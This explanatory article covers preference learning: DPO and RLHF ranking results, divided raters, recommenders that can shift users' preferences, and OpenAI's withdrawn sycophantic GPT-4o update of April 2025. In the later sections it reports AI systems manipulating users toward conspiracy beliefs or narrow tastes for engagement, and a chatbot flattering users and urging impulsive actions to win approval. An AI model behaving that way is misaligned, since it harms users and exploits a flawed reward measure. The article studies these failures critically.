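Methods that improve win rates don't necessarily improve ranking. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly by its DPO rewards, because DPO seldom corrects them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.7 percent with FocalPO and 48.2 percent with DPO. Giving the misranked pairs more weight produced worse results than DPO.

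*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed some of the ratings before training. With 30 percent reversed, a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) won only 34.5 percent of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the original ratings. The paper's own method won 55.1 percent with the same reversals. With no ratings reversed, it won 52.8 percent, although its accuracy at predicting the original preferences fell slightly.

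Other results show that training can improve ranking. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), models recovered the target order better after training on ranked answers than before, whichever method was used. The gains over DPO are sometimes small. In preliminary results from three runs in *DDO-RM* (2026), average pair accuracy was 52 percent for DPO and 56 percent for a newer method.

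*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also explains some of DPO's failures. It finds that the reference model's bias toward one answer over another is often much larger than the correction needed to match the ratings. As a result, nearly half of the pairs in its data fell in a range where DPO optimizes a different objective from RLHF.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The data contained 50 comparisons between the answers worth 1 and 0, but 5 for each of the other two pairs. DPO gave the best answer a probability of 0.21, the lowest of the three. With 10 comparisons for each pair, it gave that answer 0.48, the highest. The raters' tastes were the same in both cases, so the outcome depended on how often they compared each pair.

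RLHF's separate reward model avoids some of these problems. Razin and colleagues trained separate reward models and DPO-style rewards on the same data and found that DPO-style rewards depend more on the exact words of an answer. As a result, they were often less accurate when the test answers were paraphrases or translations of familiar ones. But they did as well as separate reward models, or better, when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

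### Whose preference the ratings show

A model could predict every rating correctly and still not have learned what people want. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, AI systems made the comparisons in the training data, and another AI system judged the win rates. The results show how well a model can produce answers that AI judges rate highly, and they are evidence about people only if those judgments match people's preferences.

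Another problem with human ratings is that when people disagree, the option they choose more often can have the lower average reward. Suppose 60 percent of raters think A is better than B by 2 points, and the other 40 percent think B is better by 10. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses A 88 percent of the time and the second group almost never does, so A wins about 53 percent of the comparisons. A would win just as often if everyone thought it was better by about 0.11 points, yet with these divided raters B is better by 2.8 points on average.

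*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this. If there are at least two types of people, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from any number of comparisons without information about who made them. Someone would also have to decide that averaging is the right way to combine people's wishes.

### Preferences that the system can change

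If raters compare a fixed list of answers before training starts, the model can't affect their ratings. But a recommender that learns from its visitors' clicks every day can affect later clicks by changing what the visitors like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for such cases. In it, a person has a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's actions can change both the outside world and $\theta$.

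In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't believe in conspiracies and rates being shown them −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one +100. Suppose he rates doing nothing 0 at the start, and the system's objective is to maximize the sum of his ratings as they come in. Showing him conspiracies for two rounds gains the system nothing, because −100 and +100 cancel. Over three rounds it gains 100 points, and the gain grows with every further round. They argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement implicitly have this objective.

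Counting only Bob's original opinion would protect him here, but if he had started as a believer, the system would work to keep him one. This objective can also make people unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that follows his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however much he comes to hate it.

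To define influence, they compare how a person's reward function develops with the system and how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. This resembles the default policy in the counterfactual repair. They then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system turns Bob into a believer |
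| The person's at the end | The system can gain by changing her mind in any way that works |
| The person's at the start | The system keeps her as she was, or pushes Derek into poetry |
| The one she would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help her improve on it, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves her preferences to develop as they would have without it | There may be little the system is allowed to do |
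| The person's at this moment, ignoring the future | The system shows clickbait, which costs it her trust later |
| That of one version of her, chosen by the designer | The designer has to know which version is right |
| That of every version she could become, none of whom may end up worse off than if the system had done nothing | Often the system may only do nothing |

The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's case can look quite different if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. For example, a boy might hate his first piano lessons and later love playing, and many people would want a teacher to influence him.

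### Simulated recommenders and real ones

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated what such incentives can do. Each simulated user had a preference, represented as a direction on a circle, and chose items that roughly matched it. Users' preferences also tended to shift towards ones that would be easier to satisfy, given what they expected the recommender to show them. One recommender was built to maximize engagement from the next choice, and another to maximize it over many choices.

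The recommender with the longer view drove users away from their starting preferences and gathered them in one small region of the circle. The other had a weaker effect of the same kind. Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-term recommender whose objective gave credit for items that users would have valued under their starting preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They then valued the items that users chose in three ways:

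| Preferences used to value the items | Next choice only | Long-term | Long-term, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its items scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' starting preferences. The new objective rewarded the measures in the lower two rows, so its high scores there are unsurprising. It also reduced engagement by about 30 percent, which is the more useful result.

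Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict users' preferences from what the recommender had shown them and what they had chosen. It did almost as well as a method that was given exact information about how the users' preferences changed. But it needed an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, as any such method does. The simulation can't show how common the problem is, because its designers chose a setting in which changing people's preferences would benefit the recommender.

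Researchers studying real recommender systems have to distinguish discovering a person's taste from creating it. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing what people saw affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence happens in practice.

If a woman clicks on more jazz each week after a music service recommends it, the service may have detected that she already loved jazz. Or hearing it may have revealed a taste to her or created one, as with the fruit buyer's first banana. Rising engagement doesn't show which of these happened.

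An experimenter could adapt the imagined banana experiment by randomly assigning people to different recommenders, then offering everybody the same wide selection for several months. An immediate difference between the groups might only mean that one group hadn't heard jazz yet, so the experimenter would need to check whether the difference lasts after both have heard plenty of it. Asking people about their tastes beforehand would help show which ones predated the recommender, though people can't report a liking for music they have never heard.

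### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for this tendency to please users at the expense of good answers.

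OpenAI trains such updates in two stages. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers, then through reinforcement learning with several *reward signals*, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, because users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

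Before release, *offline evaluations*, which use prepared questions and no live users, found no serious problem, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with everyone else's, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

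The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would give users more control over the chatbot's personality and refine its training and system prompts to discourage flattery. In the later account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and that behaviour problems could now block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testers'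 impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

### What the update had learned

There are at least three possible explanations, and different observations would support each:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Many users really prefer flattery | People who have used both versions for weeks, and know how they differ, still choose the flattering one |
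| The thumbs were a poor measure of what users want | People approve of a flattering answer at first, but think worse of it after seeing how its advice turned out |
| The system influenced its own evidence | People randomly given the flattering version later approve of flattery more than others do, when both groups rate the same answers |

A poor measure is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's account. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer soon after reading it, before they can know whether the advice was good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate answers instead of improving the answers.

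But some users may really have preferred the flattering version, as the A/B test suggested. OpenAI's decision to withdraw it isn't strong evidence against this, because the company's published principles discourage sycophancy whether or not users like it. Users may also have disagreed with one another. If most people mildly enjoyed the praise and a few acted on terrible advice, a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could favour an update that was worse on average, as in the 60 and 40 percent example.

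The April update probably did not change its users and then learn from the result, because it was in general use for only a few days. Earlier versions had been in use much longer and could have made people more used to praise. An answer can also influence its own rating immediately, by persuading a user that her bad idea is brilliant before she rates it.

Whether training was riggable depends on when OpenAI collected the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users had rated only earlier versions, nothing the new model wrote during training could change those ratings. The process could then be uninfluenceable and still produce a model that flatters users, much as Holtman's agent has a fixed goal of making its teacher smile. If new ratings kept arriving during training, the model's answers could have affected the ratings it learned from.

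OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is also uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered. The company could find out by training two versions that differ only in whether they use those ratings, then comparing how often each flatters people.
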